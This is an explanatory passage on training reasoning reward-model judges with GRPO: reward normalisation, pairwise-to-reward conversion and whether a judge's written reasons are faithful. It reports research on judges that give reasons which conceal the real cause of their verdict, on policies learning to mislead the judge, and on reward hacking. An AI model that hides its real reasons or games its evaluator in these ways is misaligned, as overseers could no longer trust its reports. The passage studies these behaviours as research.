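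Some projects give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. In standard GRPO this makes no difference, because when rewards take only two values, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever those values are. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two options and reported slightly worse results with the penalty. On one benchmark of 205 pairs, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0%, while on JudgeBench it rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. The penalty probably caused neither change, since training the same judge twice may produce differences of this size. The same may be true when a paper credits a gain of two or three points to a detail of its method.

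### A bonus that cancels out

The same property of GRPO can silently disable a reward that a developer cares about. Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes a training run that tried to encourage consistency with a bonus. The judge assessed each pair several times in each order. Each right verdict received a reward of 1. If most verdicts were right in both orders, every right verdict received a bonus of 1, for a total of 2.

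GRPO normalises within a group, and here a group consists of the judgements of one pair in one order. Either every right verdict in the group gets the bonus or none does. Take four judgements, two right and two wrong. (A real bonus would need a majority, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Without the bonus:

$$1, 1, 0, 0 \quad \rightarrow \quad \text{mean } 0.5, \text{ standard deviation } 0.5 \quad \rightarrow \quad +1, +1, -1, -1$$

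With the bonus:

$$2, 2, 0, 0 \quad \rightarrow \quad \text{mean } 1, \text{ standard deviation } 1 \quad \rightarrow \quad +1, +1, -1, -1$$

With three right out of four, both versions give +0.58 three times and −1.73 once. In general, the bonus multiplies every reward in the group by the same number $c$. The mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so $c$ cancels:

$$\frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar{a}}{c\,s_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

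Here $a_i$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{a}$ is the group's mean and $s_a$ is its standard deviation. In practice, the cancellation is not quite exact because a tiny constant is added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The average reward the developer sees rises as the judge becomes more consistent, but the bonus contributes almost nothing to the training. The researchers found this in their own code, left the results unchanged and credited none of the judge's improvement to the bonus.

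A reward for consistency has to change the pattern of rewards within a group. *J1* gives a reward of 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four judgements in one order are right, right, wrong and wrong, and their counterparts in the other order are right, wrong, right and wrong. Only the first judgement now gets a reward of 1, and the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The second judgement was right, but its advantage is negative because its counterpart was wrong. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs with a known correct answer, up from 39.1%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than a point.

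Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also let the bonus affect the update. But it would double the size of the update on pairs the judge already gets right in both orders, which are not the pairs that most need correcting.

### What the judge writes before its verdict

Four projects from 2025 made this kind of training popular. All four reward the judge's final judgement without scoring its reasoning, and they differ mainly in what they ask the judge to write.

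DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles for judging the request, then writes a critique and scores every answer from 1 to 10. It can read one answer or several at once, and with several it earns +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. An early test with GPT-4o showed why the principles needed training. Its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions stayed at about 76% when it wrote its own principles, but rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. Some of that gain comes from using the known answers to select the principles. The trained judge, based on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, averaged 69.9% over four sets of test pairs, and 67.5% without writing principles.

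DeepSeek also wanted a judge that improves when it judges the same answers repeatedly. Each run produces different principles, and the program adds up the scores. An ordinary scalar model can't benefit, because it returns the same number every time. Even Ankner and colleagues' design, which writes a critique and then computes a score from it, gained only 0.3 points from eight runs, because the score barely changed when the critique did. DeepSeek-GRM reached 71.0% with 32 runs, and 72.8% when a second reward model discarded the less trustworthy half of the judgements.

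Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek report that voting over 32 runs adds 3.1 points without this filter and 4.9 with it. Their baseline is a single run with random sampling, which scores 67.9%. A developer who wants only one judgement would turn the randomness off and get 69.9%. Compared with that score, voting alone adds 1.1 points and the filter adds another 1.8.

RM-R1, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), first sorts each request into one of two types. For maths, code and similar problems, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage chose a tidy list of symptoms over a longer explanation. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight, wrote that some items on the list, such as vision loss, were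 not typical, and chose the explanation. The verdict matched the label, but the reason was faulty because vision loss is a recognised complication of the disease. A reward that checks only the verdict can't detect this kind of error.

The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 78.8% for the 70-billion-parameter scalar model INF-ORM and 77.7% for GPT-4o. The claimed improvement of up to 4.9% is the 3.8-point lead over GPT-4o expressed as a relative gain.

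Whitehouse and colleagues prescribe less and skip the imitation stage when training their judge, J1. They prompt it for criteria, a comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. During training, J1 learned to write all three and recheck the answers in about 500 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.6% on PPE, a benchmark that combines human votes between chatbot answers with pairs whose correct answer is known. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs and from the same base model through two rounds of DPO, scored 67.9%, so online reinforcement learning added 1.7 points at this size. It added 5.7 points at 8 billion parameters.

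J1 also shows that a pointwise judge can learn from pairwise labels. The judge scores each answer without seeing the other and earns the reward if the better answer gets the higher score, so no one has to define what each score means. With one score per answer, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge reached only 57.8% on PPE. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised this to 70.0%, close to the pairwise judge's 70.4% from 32 votes. Averaging is an attractive option for a developer who needs a number for every answer and has the compute.

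Think-RM's judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B, reasons for a thousand tokens or more, long enough to try an idea, reconsider it and start again. After training on 6,000 pairs, it scored 75.1% on RM-Bench. A scalar model trained on the same pairs scored 68.3%, and judges with short reasoning scored just under 68%. Taking a majority vote over sixteen judgements raised the short-reasoning judges' scores by at most about one point, and the judge that gained the most used over three times as many tokens as one long judgement.

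### How much reinforcement learning adds

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares four ways of producing a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge for creative writing, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Without training, the judge agreed with the evaluator on 60.0% of pairs. Training it on its own judgements that reached the right verdict, a method called self-taught reasoning, gave 60.7%. Training it to imitate the reasoning of a general 32-billion-parameter model gave 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO gave 83.2%.

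The gap is very large, and the labels probably explain much of it. The gold evaluator had learned particular preferences about stories from Reddit votes. A general model does not share those preferences, however well it reasons, so a judge trained to imitate it learns the wrong ones. Self-taught reasoning uses the labels, but only to select from the judgements the judge already writes. GRPO also learns from judgements with wrong verdicts, and it keeps sampling new judgements as the judge changes.

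In the Meta experiments, which are close to the opposite case, gpt-oss-120b supplied both the labels and the reasoning to imitate, so imitation alone taught the right preferences and GRPO mostly fixed formatting. Training with GRPO alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 0.89 to 0.86, and the 4-billion-parameter judge's by less than 0.01. GRPO also took more compute, roughly 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours based on the reported running times, compared with 160 to 240 for imitation.

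The other projects fall between these extremes:

| Judge | Start of GRPO | Test pairs | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Creative writing, 4B | Untrained | Same source as training | 60.0 | 83.2 |
| Think-RM, 8B | After imitation | Same source as training | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Alibaba stories, 32B | After imitation | Same kind as training | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| J1, 70B | Untrained | PPE | 65.8 | 69.6 |
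| RM-R1 recipe, 32B | Untrained | RewardBench | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | After imitation | Four-set average | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| Think-RM, 8B | After imitation | RM-Bench | 75.2 | 75.1 |

The gains are largest on pairs that resemble the training data and shrink to between zero and four points on outside benchmarks. GRPO improved a single Think-RM model by almost 7 points on pairs from its own dataset but not at all on RM-Bench, though it cut the model's reasoning there from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. Reinforcement learning seems to teach a judge to match a particular set of labels more than it improves the judge in general. This is at most a strong hint, because the projects differ in many other ways.

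The imitation stage helps even where GRPO can work without it. For RM-R1, adding the instructions about request types and criteria to plain GRPO raised the RewardBench score from 89.5% to 90.8%. Training the model to imitate about 9,000 judgements by stronger models before GRPO raised the score further, to 91.4%. Imitation also made training steadier. In a 14-billion-parameter run without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

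Chen and colleagues also tested whether training the judge to reason improved its accuracy. A judge trained on the same data to output only a verdict averaged 77.4% over their three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for the equivalent reasoning judge. Over 60% of that difference came from RMB, where the reasoning judge led by 7 points. GPT-4 produced RMB's labels, so a judge that has imitated the reasoning of strong commercial models may have an advantage there that it would not have with human labels.

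### What the labels cannot teach

Reinforcement learning can make a judge better than the teacher it imitated. Alibaba's judge learned its reasoning from Gemini, then agreed with the screenwriters more often than Gemini did because the GRPO stage rewarded that agreement. The judge has no comparable way to improve on the screenwriters. Li and colleagues note that it reflects the preferences of their annotators, who may not represent other tastes or cultures.

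Random labeling errors, such as an annotator occasionally clicking on the wrong answer, do little harm because they largely average out over thousands of pairs. Consistent errors teach the judge a bias, and more training makes it worse. For example, if annotators usually choose the more confident answer, GRPO rewards any reasoning that ends in choosing that answer, and the judge may learn to give plausible reasons for the choice.

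Accurately labelled training pairs can also leave out things the judge needs to learn. The bad answers in J1's synthetic pairs either miss the request or get the maths wrong. Training on these pairs raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's score from 65.7% to 72.9% on the half of PPE with known correct answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the half that records human votes. The smaller J1 model gained about 4 points on both halves, so the pairs can help a model that starts out weak to predict human preferences, but they barely helped the larger one.

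Errors also accumulate when one model labels data for the next. The 4-billion-parameter creative-writing judge agreed with its gold evaluator on 83.2% of pairs, and the gold evaluator agreed with the Reddit votes on 79%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the small judge would match the votes only about 69% of the time. More GRPO could raise the small judge's agreement with the gold evaluator, but it couldn't change how often the gold evaluator matches the votes.

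## Checking whether the judge's written reasons can be relied on

A scalar reward model might score two answers at −0.4 and 1.1 but gives no reasons that a person could check. A generative judge names the criteria it applied and the faults it found, and anyone who has the two answers can look for those faults. This is an advantage, but the stated reasons may be false, or they may be true but have had no effect on the verdict. Even true reasons that did shape the verdict may not help a reader notice when it is wrong.

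An invented case shows how these come apart. A user's train leaves at 14:10, the walk to the station takes 25 minutes, and the user wants to arrive 10 minutes early. The right time to leave is 13:35. Answer A says to leave at 13:45 because the walk takes 25 minutes. Answer B says to leave at 13:35, which allows 25 minutes for the walk and 10 to spare. A judge writes:

> Answer A ignores the 25-minute walk to the station. Answer B is worded more clearly. Verdict: B.

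The verdict is right, but the main reason is false. Answer A allows for the walk and forgets the 10 minutes.

### What happens to reasons when only the verdict counts

The usual GRPO reward, as in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, depends only on the verdict. The judgement above therefore gets the same reward as one that finds the missing 10 minutes, and training reinforces its false sentence along with its verdict.

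In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They used comparisons whose annotators had explained their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, usually three to seven. The judge listed five reasons of its own, and another model matched them one to one with the human reasons, so that a single vague reason couldn't count as a match for several specific ones. The score was the share of human reasons that the judge also gave.

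In one case, a user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same set of adverts as the human annotators. The annotators gave four reasons, including that the losing set never named the product and exceeded the limit. o3 gave three of these reasons, but o3-mini gave none and instead praised the winning set's emoji and its heading, which promised adverts under 100 characters. Of 19 models tested, the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

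The researchers' evidence shows that a judge can reach the right verdict through a superficial cue. They call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model hiding its aims during training, which their evidence doesn't show.

The score also measures agreement with annotators, so a true reason gets no credit if no annotator wrote it down.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies the verdict reward by a score for the reasons:

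$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{H} \sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. With four human reasons and matches in first and third place, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. Matches in third and fourth place give only 0.21, so the judge scores higher by putting the important reasons first. In the train example, the annotator's only reason would be the missing 10 minutes, which the judge doesn't mention, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.

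Rewarding the reasons alone did not work. The judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler meta-reward, a reward based on a second model's grade of the judge's written reasons. The second model reads a reference explanation, picks out the differences that decided the comparison and checks whether the judge mentioned them. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict is correct and its reasons pass this check, and 0 otherwise. The paper's main measure is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail the check.

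| Judge and measure | Before training (%) | Verdict reward only (%) | Reasons rewarded too (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues: human reasons recovered, general requests | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Wang and colleagues: human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B: right verdicts with failing reasons | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B: right verdicts with failing reasons | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |

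Higher is better in the top two rows, and lower in the bottom two. Verdict-only training made the reasons worse in three of the four comparisons. The most striking change in the first project was in one-sided praise, where the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other. It rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0% with the verdict-only reward, and fell to 0.05% when the reward also covered the reasons.

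Better reasons also came with better judging. The larger judge that Wang and colleagues trained scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% when trained with the verdict reward alone. On a creative-writing test, the policy trained with the better judge scored 69.1% and the other scored 62.0%. On a set of hard general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Some of the better judge's advantage may come from richer labels, because it also learned from the annotators' explanations.

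Lai and colleagues argue that sound reasons predict how useful a judge will be in training. The share of cases in which a judge gave both the right verdict and passing reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the resulting policy, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. But they tested only a handful of judges, all with accuracies between about 73% and 76%, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. One judge with very poor reasons also produced a policy whose quality collapsed, and a single point like that can create much of a correlation.

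The measurements are also somewhat circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. When tested as a judge, it had the lowest failure rate of any model, 5.6% on the general requests. Its lead may come partly from the similarity between its explanations as a judge and the references it wrote.

### Checking reasons without a reference

Human explanations are expensive, and a valid reason may differ from the one on file. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, instead compare the reasons with the answers themselves. A program that uses language models splits the critique into single claims and scores three things between 0 and 1:

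- Soundness falls when the answers don't support a claim. The sentence about the walk fails here, because Answer A mentions the 25 minutes.
- Coverage measures how many important issues the critique deals with. Another model lists up to six issues before it sees the critique. If the missing 10 minutes is the only one on the list, coverage is zero.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything the judge left out favours the other answer.

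For general requests, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness has 0.25 and clarity has 0.15. Suppose the only claim that survives in the train example is that B is clearer. In the worst case, B wins on 0.15 of the weight and loses on 0.85, a balance of −0.70. The method rescales this to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1 + (0.15 - 0.85)}{2} = 0.15$$

If the judge had pointed out that A leaves out the 10 minutes the user asked for, B would also have won on correctness and instructions. The balance would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and the score 0.75. The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

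In about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs, both judgements had the right verdict, so training on the verdict alone would score them the same. With these pairs added, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge got 52.9% of RM-Bench cases right in both answer orders, up from 46.7% without them.

All these methods depend on a model to recognise bad reasons, and it may not do so reliably. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three models as graders of 2,800 explanations of why a request was denied, where an exact check could establish whether each explanation was right. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the graders gave 84–89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, a grader would have rated the faithful one higher only 54–56% of the time, where 50% is chance.

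A more concrete question worked far better. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, did so only 67% of the time. A developer building a meta-reward should therefore ask the grader a question with a definite answer, such as "Does Answer A allow for the walk?", and test the grader on cases with known answers.

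### Whether the reasons caused the verdict

A judge's stated reason can be true without having affected its verdict. The simplest way to find an unstated cause is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached made-up labels to answers, such as the year of writing or the author's education, and then swapped the labels without changing the texts. Six judges each compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. On average, the swap changed how often the judges chose the first answer by 18 percentage points for explanations and 23 for stories. The judges mentioned the label in only 10% of their written reasons when comparing explanations and 2% when comparing stories. An earlier study with the same design, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mentions.

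In one of the largest mismatches between reasons and choices, Claude 3 Haiku chose a story 71 points more often when the label dated it to 2025 and its rival to 1950 than when the labels were swapped, yet the dates never appeared in its reasons. Conversely, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons for factual answers, although swapping that label hardly changed its choices. A reader who trusted these reasons would miss a real bias in the first case and suspect a false one in the second.

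These judges are older models that were prompted to give their chosen answer before their reason, so the reason cannot have caused the choice. A reasoning judge writes its reasons first, so they can influence its choice, and the same test might give different results.

Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict does not solve the problem by itself, though. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judges pairs of summaries with the same content and false labels saying what kind of system had written each. After seeing the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. Telling them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made almost no difference. The changes fell to 5–22% when the judges had to write notes with quotations and then score only from those notes, which they could not revise. With this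 procedure, the judges also declared most of the equal pairs to be ties, while the ordinary judges almost never did. Some of the added stability may come from the judges being allowed to declare ties and doing so.

Editing an answer tests whether the judge's reasons change to match it. Sun and colleagues made small changes to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs, adding or removing an important fault. After they trained the Llama judge, it updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated an outdated claim in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. For the Qwen judge before training, the two rates were 87.2% and 30.5%, which add up to more than 100%, so some critiques both took account of the change and repeated the old claim. Sun and colleagues caution that even reasons that respond to such edits may not reflect how the model decides.

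A more direct test is to edit the judge's reasoning without changing the answers. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a version for a judge that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The experimenter keeps the prompt fixed, inserts reasoning produced under a different criterion, and measures how much the odds of each verdict change. With a written critique, the experimenter could delete the sentence about the walk and measure the probability of B again. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would mean that the false reason helped produce the right verdict, while no change would mean that it had no effect. Neither result would show that the sentence is false, so the test cannot replace comparing the critique with the answer.

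Tests of this kind are also delicate. *CRoS* (2026) examined two common tests for models that solve problems, one that cuts the reasoning short and one that adds mistakes to it. Inserting one sentence that gave away the answer moved the first test's score anywhere between 0.25 and 0.68, depending on where the sentence went. When used as training rewards, one test encouraged less informative reasoning and the other encouraged less self-correction, so they are safer as occasional checks than as training targets.

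### What a scalar model allows a person to inspect

A scalar model produces a score without written reasons, but a person can still investigate it. The most basic method is to change the answer and score it again. If adding the missing 10 minutes to Answer A barely raises its score, the model probably didn't detect the error. The test takes little effort, and no plausible critique distracts from the result.

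Another option is to train a model to return several named scores. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two output layers on one network. One learns an ordinary preference score, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. When they optimised answers against this model on prompts unlike the training data, a separate gold evaluator's quality scores held up better than with the other scalar models they tried.

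Whether the named scores explain the reward depends on how the developer combines them. If the reward is the average of the attribute scores, a low score for correctness lowers it by a known amount, whereas no written critique guarantees such an effect. If the reward comes from the preference layer, the attribute scores accompany it but don't determine it. In the experiments, the preference layer alone did about as well as an average of both, so the main benefit seems to come from training on the attributes rather than from reading their scores. A low score for correctness also doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

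Attribution methods estimate how much each word, or each part of the network, contributed to the output. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) applied such methods to 64 models, most of them generative judges and nine of them scalar. On a benchmark built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

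Answer length explains much of that gap, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. With length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, against about 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels, so the judges carried useful information that their verdicts did not reflect. On JudgeBench, where length is a poor indicator of quality, probes gained almost nothing.

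Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited activations during a run to find out which parts of the network changed the verdict. The results of a common attribution method had a correlation of only 0.31 with those effects, so a component it highlights still needs to be checked, much like a written reason. The researchers caution that finding information inside a model, or changing a verdict by editing it, does not prove that the model used that information to decide.

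### Whether the reasons help people catch mistakes

None of these experiments tested whether people catch more of a judge's errors when they read its critiques. Tapwal and colleagues leave human validation of the explanations to future work, and the other projects mostly use language models to grade the reasons. A critique that matches an annotator's reasons may be easier to check, but it may also make readers too willing to accept the verdict.

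A useful study would give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, show the critique to only some reviewers, and count both the errors they catch and the right verdicts they overturn. The second count matters in cases like the train example, where a careful reviewer would see within seconds that Answer A does allow for the walk, and might then reject a correct verdict. The mixture should also include verdicts on answers from a policy trained against the judge, since the policy may learn to write claims that mislead the judge, and those claims may then reach the reviewer through the critique.

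## Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards for the model being trained

Suppose a user asks for a toast for a colleague's retirement, and the policy writes four. A pairwise judge can establish that the first toast is better than the second, but GRPO needs a number for each toast. The developer therefore has to convert verdicts into numbers, and the method affects both the cost of training and the quality of the resulting policy.

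The rewards can be on any scale, because GRPO's normalisation removes it. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asks that better answers get higher rewards and that the gaps between rewards be proportional to the gaps in quality. Verdicts supply the first property fairly easily, but the second is harder because a verdict does not record how much better the winner was.

### Using the judge's probability

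The most direct conversion takes one reference answer and reads off the probability that the judge gives to the new answer being better:

$$r(y) = P(y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}} \mid \text{prompt}, y, y_{\text{ref}})$$

In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the reference is the answer the current policy produces when it always picks its most likely next token. Each new answer needs only one judgement.

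This suits an answer-only judge. A reasoning judge tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, because its critique settles which answer is better before it reaches the verdict. In a judge that reasons about one answer at a time, Wang and colleagues found that about 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9. The exact figures may differ for a pairwise judge, but the cause is the same.

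Suppose three toasts have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 of beating the reference, and a fourth has a probability of 0.02. The advantages are +0.59, +0.59, +0.56 and −1.73, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of the first three is best. If the fourth toast's probability is 0.97 instead, the advantages become +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. A difference of 0.02, which may be noise, now causes a large update.

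One remedy is to have the judge skip the reasoning. Doing so changed the policy's score on a chat benchmark little in the RRC experiments, from 35.8% to 35.1% with the larger judge and from 31.4% to 32.4% with the smaller one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy trained with an answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator (961) than the policy trained with a reasoning judge (803).

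### Comparing every answer with every other

Liu and colleagues at Meta ignore the probabilities and count wins. An answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers, and the bracketed term is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the judge ranks the four toasts in a strict order, the first wins all three of its comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none:

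$$1,\ \tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{3},\ 0 \quad \rightarrow \quad \text{mean } 0.5, \text{ standard deviation } 0.37 \quad \rightarrow \quad +1.34,\ +0.45,\ -0.45,\ -1.34$$

Every strict ranking of four answers gives these same advantages, whether the best toast is brilliant or barely better than the rest.

The mean reward is always 1/2 because every comparison produces exactly one win. Liu and colleagues describe it as zero, which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean from each reward. Because the mean is fixed, it can't show whether the policy is improving or getting worse during training. To measure progress, Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's on separate prompts.

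Wang and colleagues set the reward to the number of wins multiplied by 0.1. In GRPO the multiplier would normally cancel, but they add a reward of 1 for correct formatting when the policy reasons before answering. With eight answers, the wins contribute at most 0.7, so formatting counts for more than quality until the policy learns to format correctly. Results were stable for multipliers between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined above 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to amplified noise, but a large multiplier also reduces the relative weight of the formatting reward, which could explain the decline equally well.

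The main drawback of win rates is the computation they require. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls. Liu and colleagues found that training with groups of eight took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. Their pointwise runs of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, with 32 A100 processors for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge. A pairwise run of that length would take about a month, and they did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

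### Drawing an opponent from the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed with a method called bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO). For each prompt, the program picks one of the policy's answers at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets +1 and any other answer gets −1. BRPO uses these numbers as advantages without further normalisation.

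When an answer is not the reference, its expected reward is twice its win rate minus 1. Over many draws, the four toasts would average +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, the same pattern as before from far fewer comparisons. The rewards from any single draw are much cruder. If the second toast is the reference, the third and fourth both get −1. If the first toast is the reference, all the others get −1, and the policy learns nothing about how they differ.

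BRPO therefore drops a prompt when the verdicts are too one-sided, which for 16 answers means that 13 or more get the same reward. If the judge ranked all 16 in a strict order, this rule would discard more than a third of prompts, those where the reference ranked near the top or bottom of the group. The filter makes the remaining updates more informative, but the policy has already used compute to generate the discarded answers.

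Jia and colleagues decided against using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference, because the policy soon produces better answers and gains little from comparison with a weaker one. A reference from the current group improves along with the policy.

The results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of BRPO. On the creative-writing test, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model, at 57.5% against 64.7%. Yet when training started from a fine-tuned model, the policy trained with the pairwise judge and BRPO scored 3.93 according to a separate reward model, compared with 3.69 for the policy trained with the scalar model and GRPO. Human evaluators preferred the first policy's answer in 28 of 166 cases, preferred the second's in 18 and rated the rest as equal, so the lead could be due to chance. The runs also differed in both judge and training algorithm, and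 either could account for a difference in results.

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) draws a separate opponent for each answer. A win earns +2 and a loss −2, and GRPO then normalises the rewards as usual. One unlucky draw no longer spoils the rewards for the whole group, but the rewards can come out in the wrong order. If the second-best toast meets the best while the third-best meets the worst, the third-best gets the higher reward. With four answers, this happens one time in nine. A consistent judge can't produce this reversal when all the answers are compared with the same reference.

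The size of the reward matters in this design because Wei and colleagues also subtract penalties. An answer loses 5 points if it includes an outline for a short text or omits one for a long text. An answer that wins its comparison but breaks this rule scores −3, lower than the −2 of a loser that follows the rule, if neither has a length penalty.

### Comparing with fixed anchors

An anchor is a reference answer that stays the same throughout training. ByteDance researchers Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, use one anchor, $y^*$, for each prompt. They ask an answer-only judge whether the first answer is better than the second, once in each order, and average the results:

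$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid y \text{ first}, y^* \text{ second}) + P(\text{no} \mid y^* \text{ first}, y \text{ second})\big)$$

This cancels any tendency the judge has to say "yes". Suppose the new toast is identical to the anchor, and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 in either order. The two terms are 0.7 and 0.3, so the reward is 0.5.

The anchor, which Xu and colleagues call the "ground truth", is the best of several answers from the model before reinforcement learning, as chosen by a pointwise reward model. With an unselected anchor, the trained policy averaged 39.2 across six kinds of task. The average rose to 40.7 with the best of five answers and 41.7 with the best of 30. It then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50, perhaps because the reward model had begun to pick answers that exploited its errors. Even the worst of five gave a higher average, 40.1, than an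 unselected answer. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that an unselected answer may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so beating it doesn't consistently indicate quality. Neighbouring settings differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the benefit of a reasonably good anchor is more credible than the exact optimum of 30.

The policy was trained with PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a second model to predict the reward. Adding the anchor answer to that model's input raised reasoning scores from 36.8 to 39.5, since it is hard to predict the result of a comparison from only one of the two answers. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no such model.

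On a 70-billion-parameter model, the pairwise method raised the average score on ByteDance's internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 52.1 to 55.1, but on the programming test LiveCodeBench it fell from 47.4 to 45.9.

When an answer already beats its anchor easily, further improvement hardly changes the probability, so the learning signal shrinks. Xu and colleagues see this as protection against reward hacking. GRPO would largely undo the shrinking, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

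Wang and colleagues use several anchors and count how many of them an answer beats:

$$r(y_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } a_k\,]$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the anchors, which a fixed reference model writes before training, and $\alpha$ is the multiplier of 0.1. If the four toasts beat 4, 3, 1 and 0 of four anchors, their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The middle gap is wider than the other two, which a win rate within the group could not show.

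Wang and colleagues' case for fixed anchors directly contradicts Jia and colleagues' reasoning. Anchors drawn from the current policy would improve as it improved, so the same answer would earn less and less, which Wang and colleagues regard as a source of instability. This argument has limited force in GRPO, which removes any change that affects the whole group equally. It matters more that the anchors separate the answers, because once every answer beats every anchor, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Fixed anchors are therefore reasonable for a short run, but in a longer one the developer should replace them when most answers beat them.

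Anchors also save less than one might expect:

| Opponents for each answer | Comparisons for $G$ answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One shared member of the group | $G-1$ | 7 | 15 |
| One fixed anchor | $G$ | 8 | 16 |
| Four fixed anchors | $4G$ | 32 | 64 |
| Every other answer | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 |

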